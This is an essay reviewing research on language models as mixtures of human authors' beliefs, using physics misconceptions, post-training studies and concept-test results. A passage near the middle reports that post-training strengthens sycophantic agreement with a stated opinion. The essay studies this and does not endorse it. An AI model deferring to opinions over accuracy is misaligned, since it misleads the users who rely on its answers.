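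The 18th-century Condorcet jury theorem makes the role of independence precise. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the usual statement, that if each voter is right with a probability above 1/2, independently of the others, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. With a probability of 0.6, the majority is right 65 percent of the time in a group of 3 and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101. With a probability of 0.4, the majority in a group of 101 is right only 2 percent of the time.

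Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, call the theorem's assumptions very unrealistic, because people share evidence and some circumstances mislead nearly everyone. They prove a version for people who tend to be right but are sometimes misled together. In this version, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability usually levels off below certainty. The lift may well be such a case, since anyone who has pulled a bucket up from a well has felt that raising things takes effort. Adding more authors with that experience to the training text would not help.

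People who know a subject may also write more about it than people who don't. Zhang and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that everyone is equally likely to answer every question. Without that assumption, even plain sampling can be more accurate than the best author. Suppose two authors are each right 95 percent of the time on their own topic and 5 percent of the time on the other's, and each writes 90 percent of the text on their own topic. The network is right with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 on each topic, while each author averages 0.5 across the two.

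Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection and propose it as a way to overcome shared misconceptions. They prove that, for two authors, it requires the one who is better on a question to be, on the whole, more likely to write about it. In their experiment, networks became almost perfectly accurate even when each author knew only 1 percent of the facts, if there were enough authors and they mostly wrote about what they knew. But the false facts were random substitutions, so the experiment did not test whether experts can outweigh a popular misconception. In mechanics, skill selection should help more with the puck question than with the lift question, whose everyday wording favours authors who get it wrong.

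### A contradiction that no author holds

In the puck and lift example, each group of authors gave wrong answers that were consistent with each other. Voting can also produce a set of answers that matches no author's beliefs. Suppose we ask three equally weighted authors about a puck that somebody has just struck across smooth ice. The first accepts Newton's account. The second agrees that no net force acts on the puck but thinks things slow down unless something pushes them. The third accepts Newton's law but thinks drag acts on the puck.

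| | No net force acts on this puck | A body with no net force keeps its speed | This puck keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second author | Yes | No | No |
| Third author | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average probability of "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Although each author is consistent, most authors accept that no net force acts on the puck, most accept that a body with no net force on it keeps its speed, and most deny that this puck keeps its speed.

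The averaged probabilities are consistent. If two claims together imply a third, the third's probability must be at least the sum of the first two probabilities minus 1, which here is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. A person undecided among the three authors' views could reasonably hold these probabilities. The contradiction comes from turning each probability into a yes or a no separately.

Whether an ideal predictor contradicted itself would therefore depend on how someone asked the questions. In three separate contexts near zero temperature, it would answer yes, yes and no every time. At a temperature of 1, it would give that combination with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. In a single context it would never give that combination, because each answer would rule out the authors who disagreed with it, and the remaining authors would be consistent.

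Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe three judges who must decide whether a valid contract existed, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. Majorities say yes to the first two questions and no to the third. List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. A procedure that accepts any combination of consistent individual views, treats all members equally and decides every claim by the same rule cannot guarantee collective judgments that are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them.

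Their theorem is about yes-or-no judgments, and they treat degrees of confidence as a separate problem. That matches the puck example, where only the yes-or-no answers conflict.

Numerical answers can conflict in the same way. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's numbers multiply correctly, but the median productivity times the median number of workers is €2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion. A language model asked for a mass, an acceleration and a force in separate contexts could probably give three numbers that violate F = ma, even if every author in its training text gave numbers that satisfy it.

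Such a conflict arises only under fairly restrictive conditions. If one belief system has more than half the weight on every question, the model always gives that system's answers, which cannot contradict each other. Newtonian mechanics may have that much weight on many textbook questions. Two opposing belief systems with fixed weights cannot produce a conflict either, because the one with more weight always determines the answer.

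*Inconsistent belief aggregation in diverse and polarised groups* (Kopecky and Betz, 2024) reports a similar result from simulations of groups voting on claims linked by arguments. Majorities contradicted themselves mainly in groups with highly diverse opinions, not in strongly polarised or moderately diverse ones. A language model is therefore more likely to contradict itself in this way when people hold many different combinations of ideas about motion than when they are split between Newtonian physics and a single rival theory.

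### Whether networks vote like this

These voting results don't show that a language model combines the beliefs of the people who wrote its training text sentence by sentence. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022) tested this on small networks. The researchers simulated 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some items from a set of 200, such as tennis players ordered by height, and wrote texts in an artificial language that compared those items in pairs. The researchers trained a new network on each group's texts, then hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and recorded the probability the network gave each word.

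When most authors had a view about a pair and could express it in their texts, the network's probability was close to the share of authors who held that view. Rankings can produce the same kind of contradiction as the puck example. If three authors rank players A, B and C from tallest to shortest as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three will say that A is taller than B, two that B is taller than C, and two that C is taller than A.

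Some networks violated up to one in five of the constraints the researchers checked. Violations were more common where the authors' vote shares also violated the constraints, with a correlation of 0.54. The researchers take this as strong evidence that voting caused the inconsistencies, but with a correlation of that size, other causes could also have contributed substantially.

Their measure also counts more than outright contradictions. For three claims that cannot all be true, it records a violation if the two lowest probabilities add up to more than 1. In the tennis example each claim has an average probability of 2/3, so the measure records a violation even though those probabilities are coherent. It would also record one for probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, even though the most probable answers (no, yes and yes) do not conflict. The researchers leave open whether voting explains the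 contradictions of language models trained on ordinary text.

Contradictions of this kind should be less common when a language model works out one answer from others. List and Pettit describe a similar remedy for groups, in which members vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. For the puck, this gives "yes" to all three claims, even though two of the three authors reject the last one. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering may do something similar by stating the two premises and then drawing the conclusion.

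Abreu and colleagues provide some evidence that writing out the steps helps. They asked a network questions that required two facts from different areas of expertise, so that no single author could have answered them. The network got 34 percent right when it had to answer at once and over 60 percent when it first wrote down the intermediate step. A baseline that used only simple patterns in the text would have scored 20 percent.

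Without such reasoning, a low-temperature network would repeat the puck contradiction exactly. Someone who asked each question a hundred times in new contexts would get a hundred yeses to the first, a hundred yeses to the second and a hundred noes to the third. These answers would come from three authors who were each consistent, but they could easily seem to come from one confused speaker. An answer that never varies can come from a mixture because, near zero temperature, a lead of 51 to 49 produces the same hundred answers as a lead of 99 to 1.

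## What later training and assigned roles do to the mixture

The mixture described so far belongs to a base model, but most people use assistants, which have also gone through post-training. Post-training often has three stages, and each could move weight from authors who get the lift question wrong to those who get it right.

### How each stage could favour an expert

In the first stage, developers train the network on example replies. The loss is the same as in pre-training, but the text comes from different authors, who are mostly right. Few of their replies will mention lift cables, so the effect on the lift question depends on how the network generalises. Marks and colleagues propose that each example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. A careful answer about chemistry is more likely to come from an expert, so training on one gives expert personas more weight,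 which can also improve the answer about the lift.

In one case, researchers trained a language model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to state that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the 19th century. If the network stored separate answer frequencies for every question, we would not expect training on bird names to change its answer about the states.

In the second stage, people or other language models compare pairs of replies, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. The usual methods aim at

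p_new(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Σ p(z) e^(r(z)/β)

where r(y) is a reward that reflects the preferences, and β sets how closely the network must stay to its earlier probabilities. Suppose the preference for the right answer is strong enough to multiply its odds by 10. Its probability on the lift question then rises from 0.59 to 0.94. If everyday wording had lowered it to 0.35, it would rise to 0.84. Lowering the temperature could never do that. But if the raters themselves think that the cable pulls harder than gravity, the same calculation takes 0.59 down to 0.13.

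The third stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The network attempts a problem many times, a program compares the results with an answer key, and training reinforces the attempts that match. This stage doesn't reward popular misconceptions, at least on problems that have a key.

Any of these stages could instead only sharpen the network's probabilities, as a lower temperature does. Answers would then vary less, but the most probable answer to each question would stay the same. Moving weight to experts should also fix the answers to questions where a misconception used to be the most probable answer.

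### Where the variety goes

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter language model whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, the Instruct version answers directly, and the RL-Zero versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table gives each change in variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

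| Version | Example replies | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety in the first stage, probably because its 2.3 million example replies came from only two other language models. On the mixture reading, this stage replaced a vast number of authors with two similar ones. It also brought most of the improvement in accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56 percent of the time, while the Think version was right 92 percent of the time after the first stage and 93 percent at the end of training. The RL-Zero versions scored between 50 and 61 percent.

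Some of the lost variety was unrelated to wrong beliefs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers to mathematics problems, 57 to 64 percent of the loss remained, so the models' correct solutions had also become less varied. Several views may also appear in one reply. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites work by Lake and colleagues showing that post-training made replies more alike, but each reply covered more perspectives. An assistant that writes "many people expect the cable to pull harder, but the forces balance" has included both beliefs about the lift and endorsed one.

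The surviving answer may not be an expert's. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular falsehoods, taking the most common of 16 answers lowered the accuracy of the Olmo models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the models converging on the misconception that a question is meant to test.

### Sharper answers or different ones

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, provide a more direct test of sharpening. They gave three multiple-choice tests to the base and post-trained versions of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each question they calculated

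H = −Σ p log p / log M

where the sum runs over the M options and p is the probability of each. H is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely.

On MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, the average H for Qwen2.5 fell from 0.430 to 0.131. On a single four-option question, a similar drop would occur if the leading option's probability rose from about 85 to 97 percent. Accuracy barely changed, going from 71.8 to 71.7 percent. Mistral's H on the same test fell by about half, from 0.680 to 0.328, while its accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points. Sharpening alone would produce this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with a large transfer of weight to experts.

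Other results in the study look more like such a transfer. Mistral's accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 57 to 69 percent. But Qwen's fell from 85 to 83 percent on the same questions, so greater certainty is weak evidence that post-training has shifted a model toward the beliefs of people who know the answer.

Sharpening cannot fully explain the effects of post-training either, according to Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability language models gave to each person's actual responses. Post-trained models almost always predicted these responses less well than their base models did. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason.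 The post-trained models' most probable answers also matched people's answers less often, which should not have happened if post-training had only made the models more certain.

The gap was among the largest in experiments on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This training should also overwrite common mistakes about forces, although the evidence comes from psychology experiments, not mechanics.

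### What an assistant can still describe

A belief that no longer appears in an assistant's answers may still be available in another form. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, gave 59 survey questions about the economy to three pairs of base and post-trained models. In one task, a model answered repeatedly as an individual participant, and the researchers compared the distribution of its answers with that of real respondents. In the other, it directly estimated what share of people would choose each option. The researchers measured error as the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the real one.

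| Model | Answering as individuals: base | Answering as individuals: post-trained | Estimating the shares: base | Estimating the shares: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The post-trained models were much worse at answering as individuals, even at a temperature of 1.5, but two of the three were better at estimating the shares. So post-training had not erased what they had learned about public opinion. By analogy, an assistant might correctly estimate how many people think the cable pulls harder than gravity, yet never give that answer itself.

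Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays the Assistant, who plays the survey participant, and that this double role-play reduces variety. They also offer a simpler explanation, that post-training reduces variety everywhere and personas do not cause the loss. Their results do not show which explanation is correct.

Separate evidence suggests that the Assistant has a special place among the personas of at least one language model. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) told the post-trained 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to play each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. Each character wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles. The model then read the summaries, as each character and as the plain Assistant, and judged whether it had written them. As the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 0.89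 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to the pirate's.

For the characters least like the Assistant, the best predictor of these judgements was how much more certain the network's word-by-word predictions were in character than as the Assistant. When G. tried every other character as the point of comparison, the Assistant ranked among the best three of 23 for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. This suggests that the network treats the Assistant as the default speaker and compares unusual characters with it. The evidence is correlational and concerns who wrote a sentence, so it doesn't show whether the characters hold different beliefs about physics or whether the Assistant's beliefs affect theirs.

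### Asking for a student

If post-training moves weight to one speaker without deleting the others, an instruction might bring another one back. Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*. They gave GPT-4 the 30 questions of the Force Concept Inventory, with the pictures described in words. GPT-4 averaged 24.9 correct answers without a role and 24.3 when told to answer as either an engineering student or a tenth-grade pupil, a difference well within chance.

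A base model that had learned how tenth-graders write about physics should have produced a wide range of scores. Even a model that imitated them well would not imitate the same pupil every time. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe base models with much the same mixture formula as the one used here, and point out that a short description fits many people. If a language model fills in further details in two separate runs, the details will probably conflict, because each run has drawn a different person.

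Kieser and colleagues then described a misconception in the prompt and asked GPT-4 to answer as someone who had it. This time the scores varied widely, but not always as they would for a person with one false idea, who would get a particular set of questions wrong. Answering as someone who thought the stronger object in a collision exerts the greater force, GPT-4 got almost every question wrong, including questions that had nothing to do with collisions. Answering as someone who thought a real outward force acts on anything moving in a circle, it did as well as it had with no misconception.

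The researchers also printed two of the explanations. For a ball moving in a circle on a thread that breaks, GPT-4 explained which path a person with the misconception might choose, then added that the ball actually flies off in a straight line. Andreas's example of Pat and the bowling ball ended the same way. Both times, the language model described somebody's mistake without making it, much as the post-trained models in the survey study described public opinion without reproducing it.

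### Students who correct themselves too easily

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) examines whether a language model playing a student keeps a misconception when a teacher responds. For example, a student might add 1/2 and 1/4 by adding the tops and the bottoms separately, and get 2/6. A teacher giving targeted feedback would tell the student to find a common denominator. Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception, for instance by discussing multiplication, and generic feedback states only that the answer is wrong. A student who really held the misconception should respond mainly to the targeted feedback.

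The flip rate is the share of cases in which the simulated student changes to the correct answer. With F_T, F_M and F_G as the flip rates after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the researchers defined a faithfulness score, the Selective Flip Score:

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

A student who always flipped after targeted feedback and never otherwise would score 1. One who ignored the content of the feedback would score 0. These are results for four of the seven post-trained models, on arithmetic problems:

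| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on either problem set, even when prompted to consider whether the feedback was relevant. The models that most easily solved the problems unaided scored lowest. They seem to have treated any feedback as a cue to solve the problem again. In one case, a Qwen model given feedback about the wrong misconception corrected itself with a fact about absolute values that appeared only in the targeted feedback.

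The prompt gave the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so a model had to infer the misconception before it could maintain it. Do and colleagues partly addressed this difficulty by having the models explain the wrong answer before receiving feedback. Several of the stronger models gave a coherent explanation that fitted the misconception, then abandoned it just as readily. The score is also based on the assumption that real students keep a misconception until someone addresses it, but some would surely check their work when told it was wrong.

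Post-training may make this worse by increasing the influence of the other speaker's opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared a language model before and after post-training on MMLU questions that came with somebody's stated opinion. The parts of the network that retrieve answers were nearly the same in both versions, but the ten strongest parts that carry the opinion had more than twice as much effect after post-training (0.116 against 0.051). A teacher's "that's not correct" is also an opinion about an answer, but Do and colleagues found that the simulated students rarely just agreed. Most reasoned their way to the right answer, so their skill at mathematics probably matters more than deference.

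### The wrong wrong answers

Another test of whether a simulated student has a real student's beliefs is whether it chooses the same wrong answers. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten post-trained models play classrooms of pupils at four skill levels and answer 631 mathematics questions from a US national test. The simulations predicted fairly well which questions pupils find hard. For the oldest group, the combined results of three models correlated at 0.82 with the real success rates.

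The simulated pupils were poor at reproducing real pupils' mistakes. Their most popular wrong answer matched that of real pupils on only about 31 to 47 percent of questions, depending on the model. Acquaye and colleagues put chance at 20 to 25 percent, which counts all four or five options. But both answers being compared are wrong by definition, so a random choice among the wrong options would match 25 to 33 percent of the time. The weakest models therefore did about as well as guessing.

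A language model can thus lower its score to suit a role without adopting the ideas that lower a real pupil's score. The instruction described skill levels but no misconceptions, so the models had to infer what a weak pupil believes. Models that were worse at mathematics tended to predict difficulty better, perhaps because some of their mistakes were genuine and not part of the role.

### Never learned, or learned and suppressed

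These failures have two possible explanations. The model may have learned only scattered sentences from people who think that motion needs a force, rather than a complete belief system that an instruction could bring out. Or it may have learned the complete belief system in pre-training, but post-training made the Assistant so dominant that an instruction can no longer bring that system out.

Kang and colleagues offer some support for each. They report that base models, like assistants, struggle to "unknow" what a less educated person would not know, which suggests that the difficulty starts before post-training. But they also report that base models reproduce many typical human errors and faulty methods, though less often than people do. They give no figures for either observation.

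Do and colleagues showed that further training can change the behaviour. Training on about 7,000 example replies raised the arithmetic score of Qwen3 4B by 0.555. Such a large gain from so little training might mean that the model already had the misconceptions. But the examples taught it when to change an answer and when to defend it, and it could learn that without learning what else a person with the misconception would get wrong.

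The studies by Kieser, Do and Acquaye and their colleagues all used post-trained models, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Doing so would require comparing the base and post-trained versions of the same language model. That comparison could use the criteria Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) set out in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. A simulated student should apply a misconception wherever it is relevant, keep to it across equivalent questions, and show the expected level of ability on everything else.

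Both versions would read the same transcript, in which a student answers two mechanics questions as if motion needed a force. They would then give probabilities for the student's answers to new questions, some where the misconception leads to a wrong answer (such as the lift question) and some that it does not affect. A second transcript would contain two wrong answers with no common cause, to test whether the versions merely continue a run of mistakes. With the invented numbers used earlier for the puck and the lift, an ideal predictor would give a probability of about 0.95 that the student follows the misconception on the next relevant question.

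If pre-training never produced the belief system, neither version should come close to that figure, and the first transcript should have little more effect than the second. If post-training suppresses it, the base model should apply the misconception to the lift, while the post-trained version should give the Newtonian answer. The Olmo 3 copies would then show at which stage this happens. If both versions follow the misconception, the belief system survived post-training, and the earlier simulations failed because a label such as "tenth-grade pupil", or a single wrong answer, gives a language model too little information to identify an author.

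## What repeated answers to physics tests show

Researchers can also test the mixture reading without assigning roles. If a language model samples its answers from the beliefs of ordinary authors, its wrong answers to a repeated multiple-choice question should spread over the distractors in roughly the proportions in which people choose them. Suppose 60 percent of people answer a question correctly and 20, 12 and 8 percent choose its three distractors. In 30 new contexts at a temperature of 1, the model should give the right answer about 18 times and the distractors about 6, 4 and 2 times. At a temperature of 0.7, a common setting in such tests, the expected counts are about 22, 5, 2 and 1.

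A failed prediction would count against the simple idea that an assistant's wrong answers are a sample of what ordinary people believe. It would not refute the broader idea that the answers come from a mixture of human beliefs in the training text. Test-takers are mostly students, while the training text has many physicists and teachers among its writers, and post-training further changes the weight each belief gets.

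### Early resemblances to students

In 2023, it looked plausible that language models give inconsistent physics answers because their training text contains a mixture of human beliefs. Wheeler and Scherr (2023), in *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics*, gave the Force Concept Inventory to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found that it usually described the theory accurately but often misapplied it, with many of the same misconceptions as students. Its average score was 51 percent, according to a longer web account, *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, by Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt.

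In one question, a puck slides across a frictionless surface and receives a kick at right angles to its path. If the puck was moving at 3 metres per second and the kick alone would have given it a speed of 4, its new speed is 5, by Pythagoras. ChatGPT once answered that the two speeds add up, which would give 7, a mistake students often make. In another trial, it treated the brief kick as a lasting force that bends the puck's path.

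Other errors are harder to trace to human beliefs. Asked about a rocket that fires its engine at right angles to its original motion, ChatGPT answered that the rocket would fly in a circle at constant speed. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have treated this as a familiar type of question about orbits. ChatGPT also averaged 88 percent on questions about Newton's third law, including one about a collision between a truck and a car, where many students think the truck exerts the greater force.

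They judged the resemblance by reading ChatGPT's explanations and did not compare how often ChatGPT and students chose each wrong answer. In most trials they asked all the questions in one conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones.

Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) looked at the distractors on a much larger scale in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o screenshots of questions from 54 physics tests, three times each. When all three answers to a question were wrong, they were identical 53 percent of the time. Random choice among four distractors would produce three identical answers 6.25 percent of the time.

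People don't choose distractors at random either, so it is fairer to compare GPT-4o's answers with a sample of students' choices. If students' wrong answers to a question split 60, 25 and 15 percent, three wrong answers drawn from that split would all agree about 24 percent of the time, or 35 percent if the split were sharpened at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o's answers were more repetitive than that, although on some questions nearly every student who goes wrong chooses the same distractor. The researchers did not check whether GPT-4o preferred the same distractors as students.

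### A test the models had not seen

Tufino and colleagues compared how the wrong answers were spread and which wrong options were most popular. Their test has 21 questions about relative motion, such as how a moving observer sees another object move and what happens inside a falling laboratory. They had data from 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento. The test was not yet public, so memorised answers cannot explain the scores.

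The researchers gave every question 30 times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, each time in a new context and at a temperature of 0.7. The models received a screenshot of the question and had to describe the picture, reason through the physics and choose a letter. The researchers read all 1,890 responses and recorded separately whether the description was right, whether the physics was right, and whether the answer followed from the reasoning. In the main runs, reasoning mode was on for both Gemini models but off for GPT-5.2, because OpenAI did not allow users to set a temperature with it on.

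Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent and GPT-5.2 73 percent, compared with 62 percent for the students. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 scored 85 to 86 percent.

To measure the spread of the answers, Tufino and colleagues calculated the entropy of each question's answers, which is zero when all the answers are the same. All three models' answers were more concentrated than the students' (p < 0.005 for each). Part of this difference just reflects accuracy, because entropy counts right answers too. Each model answered between 10 and 17 of the questions correctly in every run, and its entropy on nearly all of those questions was zero. (The exception was Gemini 3 Flash on Q21, which has two correct options. It chose one in some runs and the other in the rest.)

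The wrong answers by themselves were also concentrated. GPT-5.2 got ten questions wrong more than once, and on seven of them it always chose the same distractor. On those ten questions, the students' favourite distractor typically accounted for only about half of their wrong answers. (Each student answered once, so this does not show how much one student would vary.)

The questions below are the ones on which students or GPT-5.2 did especially badly. Percentages are shares of all answers, right and wrong.

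| Question | Students right | Students' favourite distractor | GPT-5.2 right | GPT-5.2's favourite distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4, a drone seen from a boat | 84% | B (9%) | 0% | C (100%) |
| Q6 | 40% | B (43%) | 87% | B (13%) |
| Q11 | 30% | C (40%) | 100% | none |
| Q15, liquid on a frictionless slope | 21% | A (30%) | 7% | E (93%) |
| Q16, liquid on a slope with friction | 39% | C (24%) | 3% | A (70%) |
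| Q17, a falling pendulum | 31% | A (27%) | 60% | B (40%) |
| Q20 | 53% | A (42%) | 10% | B (47%) |
| Q21, orbital motion | 81% | A (10%) | 43% | D (57%) |

The models' most common wrong answers often differed from the students'. Counting each model separately, there were 20 cases in which a model got a question wrong at least once. In 7 of them, the model's most common wrong answer was also the students'. Choosing at random among the three wrong options for each question would produce about as many matches. All 7 matches were on questions that the model got wrong in fewer than a quarter of its runs. None of the 8 cases in which a model was wrong more often than right produced a match.

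Both Gemini models answered Q6, Q11 and Q15 correctly in every run, although on each question more students chose one particular distractor than the right answer. GPT-5.2 did well on two of them, and its usual mistake on Q15 differed from the students'. These results are the hardest to explain with the simple prediction, because a language model that sampled from these students' beliefs would usually get such questions wrong, and would do worse at a lower temperature.

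Tufino and colleagues later repeated the test with Gemini 3 Flash at a temperature of 1. It still got Q6 and Q11 right every time and Q15 right in 29 of 30 runs, so the absence of a mixture like the students' was not due to a low temperature.

### Why the models went wrong

Q4 shows how a wrong answer can repeat without reflecting a belief about motion. Roberto sits on a bridge, Alice passes on a boat, and a drone flies from one bank of the river to the other. The answer choices are that the drone's speed relative to Alice is greater than, equal to or less than its speed relative to Roberto, or that this is impossible to determine without numbers. In the picture, the drone flies at right angles to the boat's motion. Its speed relative to Alice is therefore √(d² + b²), where d is its speed relative to Roberto and b is the boat's speed, and this is always greater than d.

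GPT-5.2 answered "impossible to determine" in all 30 runs. It had misread the picture as showing the drone flying partly in the boat's direction, which would have made that answer correct. For example, if the drone flew at 4 metres per second and at 45 degrees to the boat's path, Alice would measure its speed as about 2.8 metres per second from a boat moving at 3, but about 5.9 from a boat moving at 8. The researchers found no physics errors in the 30 responses. Turning on reasoning raised the score only to 7 percent at the medium setting and 13 percent at the high one, because better reasoning doesn't correct a misread picture.

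Gemini 3 Pro split its answers to Q4 more evenly. It chose the right answer in 40 percent of runs, "impossible to determine" in another 40 percent and "less than" in 20 percent. The wrong answers again began with the model misreading the picture, although the split looks like disagreement among authors. In most of the "less than" runs, the model also assumed that boats are generally slower than drones.

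The answers to Q17 are closer to what a mixture would produce. The question is how the bob of a freely falling pendulum with a rigid rod moves relative to its falling surroundings. Gravity has no effect in that frame, so the rod keeps the bob moving in a circle at constant speed. GPT-5.2 gave this answer in 60 percent of runs. In the other 40 percent, it described the picture correctly but argued that the circular motion "cannot be sustained".

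In the 40 percent of runs that were wrong, GPT-5.2 concluded that the bob moves in a straight line, then chose parabolic motion as the nearest option. The students' most common wrong answer was a different option. If the 60 percent came from physicists and the 40 percent from people with a misconception, one would expect the wrong runs to express that misconception. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 got Q17 right in every run at both settings. The scores fit two explanations. Longer reasoning may have shifted weight to authors who know the physics, or GPT-5.2 may already have been able to work out the answer and had made a mistake in a short argument.

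Q21 followed a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 read the picture correctly but made physics errors in 17 of 30 runs, always choosing a distractor that few students chose. Reasoning raised its score from 43 percent to 97 percent at the medium setting and 93 percent at the high one.

In the Italian original, the first question of the test describes a reference frame as fixed to a body. The English translation called the frame "comoving", and with that wording GPT-5.2 was wrong in 97 percent of runs, although 87 percent of students got the question right. When Tufino and colleagues replaced the word with "attached", GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 80 percent. Both Gemini models answered correctly every time with either wording.

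"Comoving" is a technical term in relativity, and it may have led GPT-5.2 to write as a specialist would. But it also changed the question's meaning for readers who knew the technical sense. Two physicists who agreed about motion could give different answers because they understood the word differently. Changing the spelling or tone would be a cleaner test of whether the model's answers reflect a mixture of human beliefs.

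Misread pictures also caused many of the other errors, including all of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers. Kortemeyer and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4o, which got 81 percent of text-only questions right but only 49 percent of those that required information from a picture. These errors explain why the models' most common wrong answers differed from the students'. Text-only questions are better for studying which beliefs the models learned from text, because misread pictures reveal little about those beliefs.

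### Student-like probabilities behind repeated answers

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, found more resemblance to students in the probabilities that models gave to answers. They collected 3,202 four-option questions, 636 of them in physics, with data on students' choices, and tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the probability each model gave to the letters A to D and, in a separate test, to the full text of each option.

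The probabilities that models gave the distractors correlated with how often students chose them, at 0.28 to 0.37 for the answer letters and 0.13 to 0.18 for the full text. When a model's most probable letter was wrong, it was the distractor students chose most often 49 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. The rate was highest for the largest Qwen model, which got only 435 questions wrong. These results pool six subjects, so the resemblance may be weaker or stronger in physics.

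This resemblance is compatible with the repetitive answers that Tufino and colleagues found. Suppose 64 percent of students get a question right, and 24, 8 and 4 percent choose the three distractors. Suppose also that a language model gives the right answer a probability of 0.964 and the same distractors probabilities of 0.024, 0.008 and 0.004, exactly a tenth of the students' shares. The model's probabilities for the distractors would correlate perfectly with the students' choices, but in 30 runs at a temperature of 0.7, it would have an 82 percent chance of answering correctly every time.

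Repeated answers depend heavily on the distractors' total probability, which the correlation doesn't measure. On another question, the same model might give a distractor a probability of 0.964 and repeat that wrong answer almost every time. Liu and colleagues took one answer to each of thousands of questions, so they could detect a preference for the students' favourites across questions even if the model always gave the same answer to any given question.

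Evidence from other subjects supports part of this explanation. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared 18 post-trained models with people on reading, history and economics questions. The largest models tended to put almost all the probability on one option. Raising the temperature brought their probabilities closer to people's choices, even though it cannot change which wrong answer is the most probable.

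But the models' probabilities for the different distractors only weakly resembled people's choices, so they added little to a prediction of those choices. Säuberli and colleagues chose the best temperature for each model and set of questions, then compared the results with a formula that gives every distractor the same probability. Only a few very large models did clearly better than the formula, and only on one set of English reading questions.

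If post-training had hidden a student-like mixture, base models should resemble students more closely than post-trained models do. Säuberli and colleagues found that base models resembled students slightly less, and Liu and colleagues also generally found lower correlations for base models. Binz and colleagues found the opposite in psychology experiments. The results from Säuberli and Liu may only mean that base models handle the multiple-choice format less well, but they don't support the idea that post-training hides a good imitation of students.

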